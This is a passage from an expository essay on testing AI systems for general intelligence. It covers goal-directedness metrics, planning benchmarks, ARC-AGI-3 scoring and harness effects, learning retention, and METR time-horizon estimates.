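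Even for long goals, the agent may know little about rare events. If a loaf catches fire with probability 0.01, the limit on the error at depth 21 is about 0.03, three times the probability. The theorem proves that the agent's policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table of stored responses that succeeded at every long goal would also satisfy the theorem. So a tester can't use the proof to determine whether a system is planning or retrieving, though the proof shows that retrieval on that scale would require the same knowledge of the environment.

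Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At a goal depth of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. But the agents planned with an explicit model they had learned, so the experiment tested how well the method recovers a model known to exist, not whether agents without an explicit model develop one.

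*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that they can't fully observe, which brings it closer to real systems. For agents that randomise, the proof requires δ to be below 0.5. Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough.

### Lacking an ability or failing to use it

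A system may fail a planning test because it lacks an ability the task requires or because it has the ability but doesn't use it. A tester needs to know which, because a different prompt could be enough to make the system use an ability it already has.

Everitt and colleagues separate the two by testing the abilities on their own. They use the results to calculate how well a model would do on a larger task if it used its abilities fully, and compare this with how well it actually does:

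goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (full-use score − random score)

A score of 1 means the model fully uses its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than acting at random. For example, suppose random choices build towers averaging 15 cm, and a model measures well enough to average 18 cm. If its towers actually average 17 cm, its goal-directedness is 2/3. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does the best it can with those measurements.

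The tasks take place in a text-based world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model can measure a block as often as it likes, but the readings are noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. There are four main tasks:

- **Information gathering:** build the highest possible tower from two blocks.
- **Cognitive effort:** given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
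- **Plan and execute:** work out the two towers and also build them, in a world that replaces 20% of actions with random ones and adds a distracting Wikipedia passage to 20% of its updates.
- **Combined:** do the same without being told the heights.

The separate ability tests include estimating one block's height, listing possible arrangements, calculating the tower heights in an arrangement, picking the best arrangement and building a specified one. For the information-gathering task, the researchers added each model's typical measurement errors to the true heights and simulated choosing the two blocks that looked tallest. They ran this simulation 10,000 times to get the full-use score.

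They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most didn't use their abilities fully, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and their remaining shortfall could be due to chance.

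The results on plan and execute show why it is useful to distinguish ability from goal-directedness. No model did the task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on goal-directedness, so they fell short mostly because they lacked ability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were not fully using an ability they had, since they could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly yet did no better than the others on the whole task.

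Gemini 2.0 Flash gathered information better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but encouragement fell far short of closing the gap.

The method assumes that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one. A model that was equally careless on both would look incapable rather than careless, and could get a perfect score for goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, because these models often made up the environment's replies. All eight models tested are now well out of date, so we can learn little about Astra from their scores, but a tester could use the same method on Astra.

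### Planning in newer models

Newer models plan far better than those did. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on 360 newly generated tasks based on an international planning competition, such as delivering packages by truck or rearranging hundreds of blocks. A separate program checked every plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks without tools, while the best conventional planning program solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, and the much older GPT-3.5 solved none. Some plans had more than 200 steps. The conventional programs need far less computing power.

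A high total score can still hide a specific weakness. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed which of 1,040 planning questions different language models answered correctly. A statistical model with two separate abilities fitted the answers best. One ability is judging whether an action is possible now and what it would change. The other is judging whether a goal is reachable and what must happen on the way to it. Strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in the other, because the chances of success multiply. A language model with a 90% chance on the first and a 30% chance on the second would answer 27% of questions correctly.

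Larger models and longer written reasoning improved the first ability but barely affected the second. Huang and colleagues studied fairly small open models, with at most 27 billion parameters, so frontier models may not have the same weakness. The long valid plans that Corrêa and colleagues collected suggest that the best frontier models have at least partly overcome it. But Astra's trouble with the drawer looks similar, because Astra took an action that was possible but put the next subgoal out of reach.

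Other robot tests of Astra give mixed results. The Galbot Team (2026) report in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* that it followed 92% of navigation instructions and found the target object in 82% of searches, though with large detours. It failed all five attempts at an obstacle course, but the course tested control of a body's movements as well as planning. Such failures matter little if the tester is only assessing office work.

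Revising, the last step of the cycle, needs its own test because a system can make a good first plan and then stick to it too long. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), people and models played a game in which they filled fishing nets by collecting three kinds of sea animal. Switching to another animal lost the progress made, but was sometimes worth it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up its first choice in only 10 of 40 runs, and never more than once in a run. It filled fewer nets than the human players.

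Astra may be better at revising than its predecessors. In the first 40 steps of long runs on the computer tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), 28% of Astra's commands repeated an earlier one, compared with 50% for GPT-5.6-sol. This is weak evidence because repeating a command is sometimes sensible, as when rerunning a test after fixing a bug.

### Changing the goal

The test for goal flexibility changes the goal but keeps the environment the same, because otherwise a drop in performance might only show that the system didn't know the new environment.

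The new goal should also be about as hard as the old one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B could find its way through grids of open squares and walls. The test then swapped the start and the goal, which leaves the walls and the length of the shortest route unchanged. The swap made no statistically significant difference to the model's performance, as expected if it was working out routes to a goal. A model that had only learned to head for one corner would have done much worse.

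A harder version changes the goal partway through. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes tests in which agents first had to minimise emissions and then switch to maximising profit. Newer models consistently identified the new goal, but most didn't pursue it consistently. In the version with a longer first phase, GPT-5.1 was the only model that reliably stopped drifting from the new goal within ten steps. The tester therefore has to score a system's actions rather than only ask it to state its goal.

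The most informative goals are ones the system probably wasn't trained on. Testers can rarely inspect the training data, but they can combine conditions that no one would normally want together. In a simulated bakery, the goal might be to end every day with a prime number of unsold rolls while never letting more than two customers wait. An agent that understands the shop can plan for this, even though no manual describes how. The tester should first confirm that the goal is achievable and state it clearly. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, instead makes players work out the goal, which tests learning as well as flexibility.

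People and machines both normally do somewhat worse on strange goals, so a tester can learn more from the kinds of errors a system makes than from their number. A planner that finds a goal difficult should make many kinds of mistakes, while a system that relies on stored responses will tend to keep doing what the old goal required. A model may also refuse a new goal if it is harmful. The tester should record refusals separately, because they don't show that the model lacks the ability.

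### How the check goes wrong

A system may produce a plan from memory because it saw the task, or a very similar one, in training. Corrêa and colleagues checked for this by replacing every meaningful name in their tasks, such as "drive" or "truck", with a random string while keeping the logic the same. The number of solved tasks fell from 20 to none for GPT-4.1 and from 205 to 152 for GPT-5, but only from 245 to 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

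A drop after renaming doesn't prove memorisation, because meaningful names also help with planning. And a model that does well may have recognised the task despite the new names. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight types of task, including the block-stacking puzzles, from their structure alone, but never the other four. If it had relied on remembering the tasks, its total should have fallen more on the types it didn't recognise. It fell by seven on each group, from 104 to 97 on the recognised types and from 141 to 134 on the rest, which is good evidence that most of its success came from planning.

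**Hints in the prompt** can do part of the evaluating or planning for the system. In three of their four tasks, Everitt and colleagues had to nudge the models so that every model would take into account that its first idea for arranging the blocks might not be the best. Corrêa and colleagues included a checklist of common pitfalls in their prompt. Such help is reasonable in a test of some other ability, but it can hide a weakness in the ability it replaces. Rerunning the test without the hint shows how much the system depended on it.

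An object in the environment can also suggest a goal. When Arghal and colleagues put a locked door in the grid, GPT-OSS-20B fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the useless key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. Its perfect results with the door could therefore come partly from a learned association between keys and progress in games. Adding a decoy, such as a key with no door, is an easy way to test for this.

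A model may write down a good plan and then do something else. In one of Everitt and colleagues' runs, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure each several times. It didn't, and it built a poor pair of towers. Three of its readings were above 10 cm, higher than any block could be. A tester who graded only the written reasoning would have given it credit for a plan it never carried out.

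Conversely, a model sometimes holds better information than it expresses. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was valid. The classifier was right 66% of the time on average, while the models' stated judgments were right 50% of the time.

Arghal and colleagues used similar methods to find out what GPT-OSS-20B represented before it wrote any reasoning. From its internal activity, they could reconstruct a rough map of the grid and predict its next move 41.5% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. After the written reasoning, this rose to 66.5%. The move was therefore partly determined before the model wrote anything, but the reasoning probably still contributed. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the grid had matched the reconstructed map, which suggests that those mistakes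 came from representing the grid incorrectly rather than from planning badly.

These methods show what information is present in a model, but not whether it causes the model's actions. Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity directly, and its moves changed only when they altered all its layers at once. Testers without access to a model's internals can run a cruder experiment by changing one fact or step in its written reasoning, letting the model continue from there, and seeing whether its action changes to match.

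## Checking whether it acquires new competencies

The definition also requires a system to acquire competencies it lacks, as the bus driver does when she learns to handle dough. Planning tests alone can't show this, because a system could pass every one with abilities it already had. A tester therefore has to give the system a task it can't yet do, then record whether it learns and how much help it needs.

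### Why skill alone is weak evidence

A system can have many skills and still be slow to learn new ones, like Alice, who memorised her routes without learning the map. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that developers can give a system any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Skill gained this way doesn't show how well the system generalises to situations unlike those it has met before.

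Chess shows why people easily miss this. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using an ability that could have produced many other skills. A chess program, however, may owe all its skill to its programmers. Defenders of such programs often accuse critics who won't call them intelligent of moving the goalposts. Chollet replies that the defenders confuse the process of intelligence, which took place in the programmers' heads, with its product. In his view, a task can demonstrate intelligence only if it consists of acquiring skills across a broad range of other tasks.

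### Chollet's definition

Chollet's definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency uses four quantities:

- **Scope** is the set of tasks over which the tester measures the system.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share of a task's solution that the training situations don't reveal. It is 0 if training covers everything in the test.
- **Priors** are the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts learning.
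- **Experience** is the amount of new information about the solution that the system receives while learning, measured on the same scale.

For one task and one course of training, the core of his formula is:

score = skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The full version also weights tasks by their value, accounts for different possible courses of training, and averages over the scope. The invented numbers below compare two learners on one task, baking bread in an unfamiliar kitchen.

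| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Skill reached | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Priors | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Experience | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Score | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Learner A bakes better bread, but its developers gave it most of the answer and trained it in kitchens much like the one in the test. Learner B scores four times as high as A because it had half the priors and half the experience, and had to go further beyond its training. Widening the scope can increase this ratio. If the scope also includes organising a chess tournament, on which A scores 0 and B scores 0.4, their averages are 0.1 and 0.6, so B scores six times as high.

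A tester can't calculate these scores exactly for real systems, because Chollet measures solutions by their Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general.

The formula also measures efficiency, which the definition doesn't require. A system that needs a million practice loaves to learn baking still acquires the skill, and it may then be as dangerous or as useful as one that needed ten. Efficiency matters because many situations don't allow a million attempts. The bus driver, for example, can't open a thousand bakeries that fail before one succeeds. A tester should therefore report what the system learned separately from how much practice it needed.

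### Puzzles that resist memorisation

Chollet's practical solution was a test that keeps priors and experience small for everyone who takes it. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with one colour. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist.

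Machines did badly for years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. In 2024, the best entry reached 53.5% on the private puzzles using test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights during the test. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about 300 seconds instead of 30. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives that year's winning score as 24%.

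Even these puzzles turned out to be vulnerable to skill gained by training on similar ones. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation suspects that this happened to both sets, intentionally or not. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained numbers and never mentioned ARC or colours. Yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the colour code that ARC puzzles use.

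Scores have risen substantially since then, however. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in this year's competition. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won with 91.25%. In the same competition, a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That result is closer to what Chollet wanted to reward, because the model can't have held much general knowledge and its priors were probably far smaller than those of a frontier model.

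### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The player learns from the instructions that this is a game and that the goal is to win, but not what winning consists of.

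The player therefore has to explore, work out the rules, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. In one game, the player moves through something like a maze with guards and patrols. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones, so a player who only memorised the solution to level two would get stuck on level five.

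To keep the games unfamiliar, the designers used no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and avoided conventions such as green for "go". They also compared the games with one another, and judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They kept 110 of the 135 games private, and made these harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

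The foundation tested nearly 500 members of the public in San Francisco to find out how people learn the games. About ten people tried each game, and each person had one attempt at it. The foundation often states that people can solve 100% of the games, which is true in that at least two people finished each one, but a typical person doesn't finish them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games. People completed every level in 145 of those attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, compared with two of the fourteen who tried one of the hardest.

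### How the scoring works

The official score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with a human baseline. An action is a move that affects the game, so reasoning and calculation between moves are not counted.

The baseline h is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. (With an even number of people, it is the slower of the middle two.) ARC Prize originally used the second-best player, but a lucky early choice could give that player an unbeatable total. If the system completes the level in a actions, its score for the level is:

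S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Suppose the baseline is 30 actions and the system takes 50. The ratio is 0.6, and squaring it gives a score of 36%. Squaring heavily penalizes trial and error, so a system that took ten times the baseline number of actions would score 1%. In practice, official runs stop at five times the human median, where the score is 4%.

The limit of 1.15 prevents one shortcut from dominating the result. If the system finished this level in 20 actions, its ratio would be 1.5, which the formula cuts to 1.15. The formula then squares the limited ratio, so the highest possible level score is 132.25%, not the 115% given in the technical report.

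Later levels count for more. For a game with n levels, of which the system completes the first k, the score is:

game score = min[ (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), Σ l × S(l) / (1 + 2 + … + n) ]

Here S(l) is the score for level l, and levels the system didn't complete score 0. Suppose the system matches the baseline on the first three levels of a six-level game, scores 0.36 on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. The weighted sum is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.36 = 7.44, and dividing by 21 gives 35.4%. The first part of the formula limits the score to 10/21, or 47.6%, however fast the system was on those four levels. The final result is the unweighted average of the scores for all games.

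A score of 100% is well above average human performance, because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

RHAE measures only part of what Chollet defined. Counting actions measures experience inside the game well, but the score doesn't account for priors. A model that had trained on a million similar games would get full credit for learning quickly. The differences between public and private games make this less likely, but outsiders can't inspect the training data of commercial models.

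### The scores in 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Two months later, newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic did no better, and ARC Prize examined 160 replays to find out why in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In one common failure, a model correctly identified what a single action did but was wrong about how the game as a whole worked.

The scores then rose very quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for Astra, each from a different harness. The standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long.

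| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The December figures come from Faisal's report. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentioned only the 99.9%, and many people compared this with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, since both scores came from runs with the standard harness. That is still an eightfold increase in about two months.

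At its highest reasoning setting with the adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

Learning the games cost much more with Astra than with human players. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the test set, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game attempted, before small bonuses.

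The competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, tested smaller systems that had to run offline. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a similar entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with an open model, a single graphics card and nine hours. Its agents tested guesses about each game's rules in short bursts of moves and recorded which ones held up. Within about a year, the best entries had gone from searching for wins to testing explanations. The winner of a 2025 preview competition on a few early games had scored 12.58% with a network that learned which actions would change the picture, then explored as much as it could to try to find a win by chance.

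These entries are less informative about general intelligence than Astra's results, because their designers knew what kind of game was coming. Chollet distinguishes situations that are new to the system from situations that are also new to its developers. Only the second kind rules out a developer having done some of the learning in advance.

### The model and its harness

Astra's score depended more on the harness than on reasoning effort. With the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7%, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. The weights were the same in both sets of runs, so it is unclear whether the competence belongs to the model alone or to the model and harness together.

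In OpenAI's experiment with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead of deleting old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

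People in the study had no notepads, but they kept their memories between moves, so the adapter is closer to the human conditions. It also contains no advice about how to play. A person who forgot every thought after ten seconds would also be terrible at these games, and we wouldn't conclude that they couldn't learn. This is a good reason to credit Astra with the competence it showed in the adapter runs.

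ARC Prize has a reasonable case for keeping the standard harness too. That harness allows direct comparisons between companies, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But the standard score partly measures how well a model writes notes to itself, which is a useful skill but a different one from learning a game. ARC Prize now publishes both results.

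Schema, a harness from Impossible Research, is a harder case. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe how it makes a model work like a physicist. The model decides which objects and properties matter, writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 98.98%.

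Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the standard harness, 38.3% with a working memory and 95.35% with Schema, which gives a rough idea of what each addition contributed. Some of the last increase came from reruns, because Zeng and colleagues repeated every game that scored below 80 with a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. The rest came from software that gave the model a method for investigating a game, and working out such a method is part of what the test is supposed to measure.

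The physicist's method may not have been essential, though. Strands Agents, a project that makes software for building AI agents, adapted a simpler harness called PRO-LONG, which keeps a complete record of the game outside the model and retrieves only the relevant parts. It scored similarly to Schema while using 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens (the units of text companies charge for). A model that can search its own history and write code seems to need much less instruction than Schema provides.

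ARC Prize's strongest evidence against custom harnesses is that their benefits are uneven. It asked researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the others. One harness, from Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. Neither game was among the three given to the researchers, so these results don't show that the harness helped only with familiar games. ARC Prize nonetheless presents them as a failure to transfer to unseen games, and The Decoder described the first game as a known one. ARC Prize has a clearer example in its own harness, which scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions, without learning anything.

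The practical rule from these cases is to freeze the harness before choosing the tasks. Anything the complete system then learns counts as its own acquisition, because nobody could have put the answers into the software. OpenAI's adapter comes close to passing because it uses general memory features that were already part of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. The replay harness fails. Schema's public results also fail, because its designers could study the games they were reporting on, but Schema could pass if they ran the unchanged harness on private games or another kind of task.

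The boundary also matters less when a model can build its own tools. Astra wrote a separate toolkit for each game when ARC Prize gave it a place to run code. In the maze game, it began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat, one for predicting the patrols, and one for comparing its predictions with what happened. Astra came up with much of Schema's method on its own.

### What a perfect score leaves open

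ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It said at launch that saturating its benchmark would not prove a model was AGI. After testing Astra, it called the results a major milestone but repeated that it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

Its reasons were that the games have a narrow format, their rules never involve chance, and each one has a definite end. A bakery has none of these properties. The bus driver's bread depends partly on the weather, her customers' tastes change, and her work has no definite end.

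The games are also short. Most people who finished one took well under twenty minutes, whereas many human competencies take months to acquire and depend on feedback that arrives late. Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence that it can learn how a small, orderly world works from little experience. Finding out whether it can learn to run a bakery would still require a test that more closely resembles that job.

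### Learning that lasts

All these results concern learning within one session. The standard harness lets a model keep its notes during a game but not afterwards, so a model that has cleared 54 games starts the 55th with nothing it learned from them. This is as if the bus driver learned to make rye bread on Monday and had to start again on Tuesday.

Herd's definition of AGI requires continuous learning from experience, and the word "repeatedly" in the definition suggests the same. An agent that loses each new competence can't use it to acquire the next one. A system can keep what it learns mainly in the model's weights or in records outside the model that it can read later.

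Most of the year's successful systems used records. Frieder's agents saved confirmed rules and reusable programs in files, which remained available after the model's working memory filled up and was reset. No weights changed in response to the test games. Frieder trained the weights for one entry with reinforcement learning, but did so before the test.

Agno, a company that sells software for building agents, tested whether such records help a different model. A strong model played ARC-AGI-3 games and wrote down what it learned, and a smaller model then played with those notes. The smaller model's score rose from 37.33 to 96.42, at about a third of the cost. The competence outlasted the session and moved from one model to another. People can't transfer skills nearly so easily. However, notes about a game can contain its solution, so a tester would need to try the smaller model on games the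 notes don't cover to find out whether it had learned anything more general.

Whether notes count as learning is partly a matter of taste. A baker with no long-term memory can still bake from an excellent recipe book. But relying on notes has practical drawbacks, because some competencies are hard to write down, such as recognising by touch when dough is ready, and notes take longer to read as they accumulate. A tester doesn't need to decide whether notes count as learning, because the same test can be used whether a competency is stored in notes or in long-term memory.

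The test needs a second session. ARC Prize already estimates the fewest actions a player would need who understood the game from the start. The difference between this number and a player's first attempt is roughly the cost of learning. So a tester can close the session, start a new one with only what the system normally keeps, and calculate:

retention = (first attempt − second attempt) / (first attempt − fewest possible)

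If a system needs 40 actions the first time and 19 the second, and the minimum is 12, its retention is (40 − 19)/(40 − 12), or 75%. A system that starts from nothing each time would score about 0. Changing some details of the level before the second attempt would prevent the system from simply repeating its old moves.

Evaluators should also check whether the system still has its older skills, since training a neural network on something new can damage what it learned before, and whether learning one game makes the next one easier. The second check matters most for the definition, because an agent that improves at learning will acquire later competencies faster than one would predict from testing its first.

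### Do language models only recombine what they have stored?

In 2023, Ruthenis claimed that language models lack general intelligence because they only recombine abstractions they stored during training. An abstraction here is a reusable concept, such as "lock", "queue" or "supply and demand". On this view, a model can look clever on problems that fit its stored concepts, but it can't form the new concepts that other problems require.

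The results from early 2026 fitted this claim well. Models that could write complex software scored below 1% on games that most adults can at least start to play. That spring, the foundation's technical report concluded that the reasoning ability of AI models, unlike that of humans, is tied to what they know.

Astra's results are hard to reconcile with any version of the claim that predicts failure. On nearly every level, Astra found good rules of thumb without much trial and error, which is one of Ruthenis's descriptions of general intelligence. It also invented a compact notation for each game, with symbols for the lengths of moving parts, the positions of controls and the order of planned moves.

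The games use only core knowledge, such as objects, shapes, gravity and pursuit, so a model that stored these concepts in training could solve every game by combining them in new ways. Astra's notation also borrows from algebra and programming. Someone could defend the claim on these grounds, but the people in the study also solved the games by combining concepts they already had. If combining known concepts is enough to learn an unfamiliar world faster than most people, it is enough for much of what the definition calls acquiring a competence.

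These games don't rule out a narrower version of the claim, because a test built entirely from familiar concepts can't show whether a system can create an unfamiliar one. Mathematics is a better place to look. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team connected its results with the year's mathematical discoveries, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Even if the proof only combines older ideas, mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis since 1859 without finding that combination, so "only recombining" would no longer describe much of a limitation. Alpöge's part in the work makes it harder to say how much of the invention was Claude's.

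Ruthenis also holds that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't. The rise from 0.5% to 99.9% in six months looks more like fast progress through the middle of the scale than a system suddenly acquiring it. The scoring exaggerates the jump because squaring keeps inefficient players close to zero, and the two figures come from different harnesses. With its reasoning kept, GPT-5.6 Sol had already reached 38.3% on the easier public games in July, not far below the estimated human average of 48%.

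ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than new uses of known ones. For that test to bear on Ruthenis's claim, its designers must define in advance what counts as a new idea. Otherwise, anyone could later describe a successful answer as a recombination of old ideas.

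## Checking whether it sustains long tasks, gathers resources and improves AI

Most goals take many rounds of evaluating, planning and acquiring, and a system that handles one round well can still fail over a hundred, because small error rates compound. If each step succeeds with probability p, and a single error ruins the whole task, the chance of completing n steps is

P(success) = pⁿ

If a system has a 99% chance of completing each step, it completes ten steps in a row about 90% of the time, 100 steps about 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. A tester who checked only single steps would rate it nearly perfect and miss how often it fails at long tasks.

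The bus driver makes plenty of mistakes in a month, but her bakery survives because she notices most of them. When the wrong flour arrives, she sends it back. Suppose a system catches and repairs a share c of its errors before they do any damage. The chance of success becomes

P(success) = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)]ⁿ

If the system catches half its errors, it completes 100 steps 61% of the time. If it catches nine in ten, it completes them 90% of the time, and its chance falls back to 37% only at 1,000 steps. Catching nine errors in ten helps as much as making a tenth as many. But the formula overstates the system's chances, because repairs take time and some mistakes, such as signing the wrong lease, are hard to undo. It also treats errors as independent, although one false belief in a system's notes can spoil every later step.

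A tester can measure c by planting errors. For example, on day three of running a simulated bakery, the system might receive an invoice with the wrong total. The tester records whether the system notices the error, how many steps that takes, and whether it fixes the consequences as well as the total.

### How METR estimates time horizons

Steps are hard to count in real work, so testers rely on time horizons. The best-known ones come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

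1. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. It connects the AI model to a harness and runs it six times on each task.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length.
4. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80%.

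The curve is logistic, which means that the logarithm of the odds of success falls by a fixed amount each time the task's length doubles:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = b × log₂(h / t)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls off.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. Models typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as one long task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. This is close to what "repeatedly" means in the definition.

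The horizons have grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method and measured a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used more tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 5 hours 20 minutes, and the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours at 50% success and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%.

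METR's newest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The two figures are consistent, since 12 hours in February would grow at that rate to about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI released Astra.

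### The gap between 50% and 80%

The tasks Opus 4.6 completes 80% of the time are a tenth as long as those it completes half the time. The 80% figure matters more to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it, and even that success rate is low for many purposes. If a job consists of five tasks, each with an 80% chance of success, all five succeed only 33% of the time.

Compounding errors alone would make the gap about threefold, rather than tenfold. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps and an 80% chance of completing 22, and the ratio is about the same for any constant error rate. Something else must be widening the gap, and METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that some tasks are consistently harder for it than others of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on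 about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips explained everything, repeated runs would have given mixed results on nearly all of them.

A time horizon reflects both how reliably a model keeps going and how many of the tasks it has the competence for. Running the model again, or having it check its work, may help with a task it sometimes completes, but probably not with one it always fails. A tester should therefore run each task several times and report how many tasks the model completes always, sometimes and never.

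### How far to trust the figures

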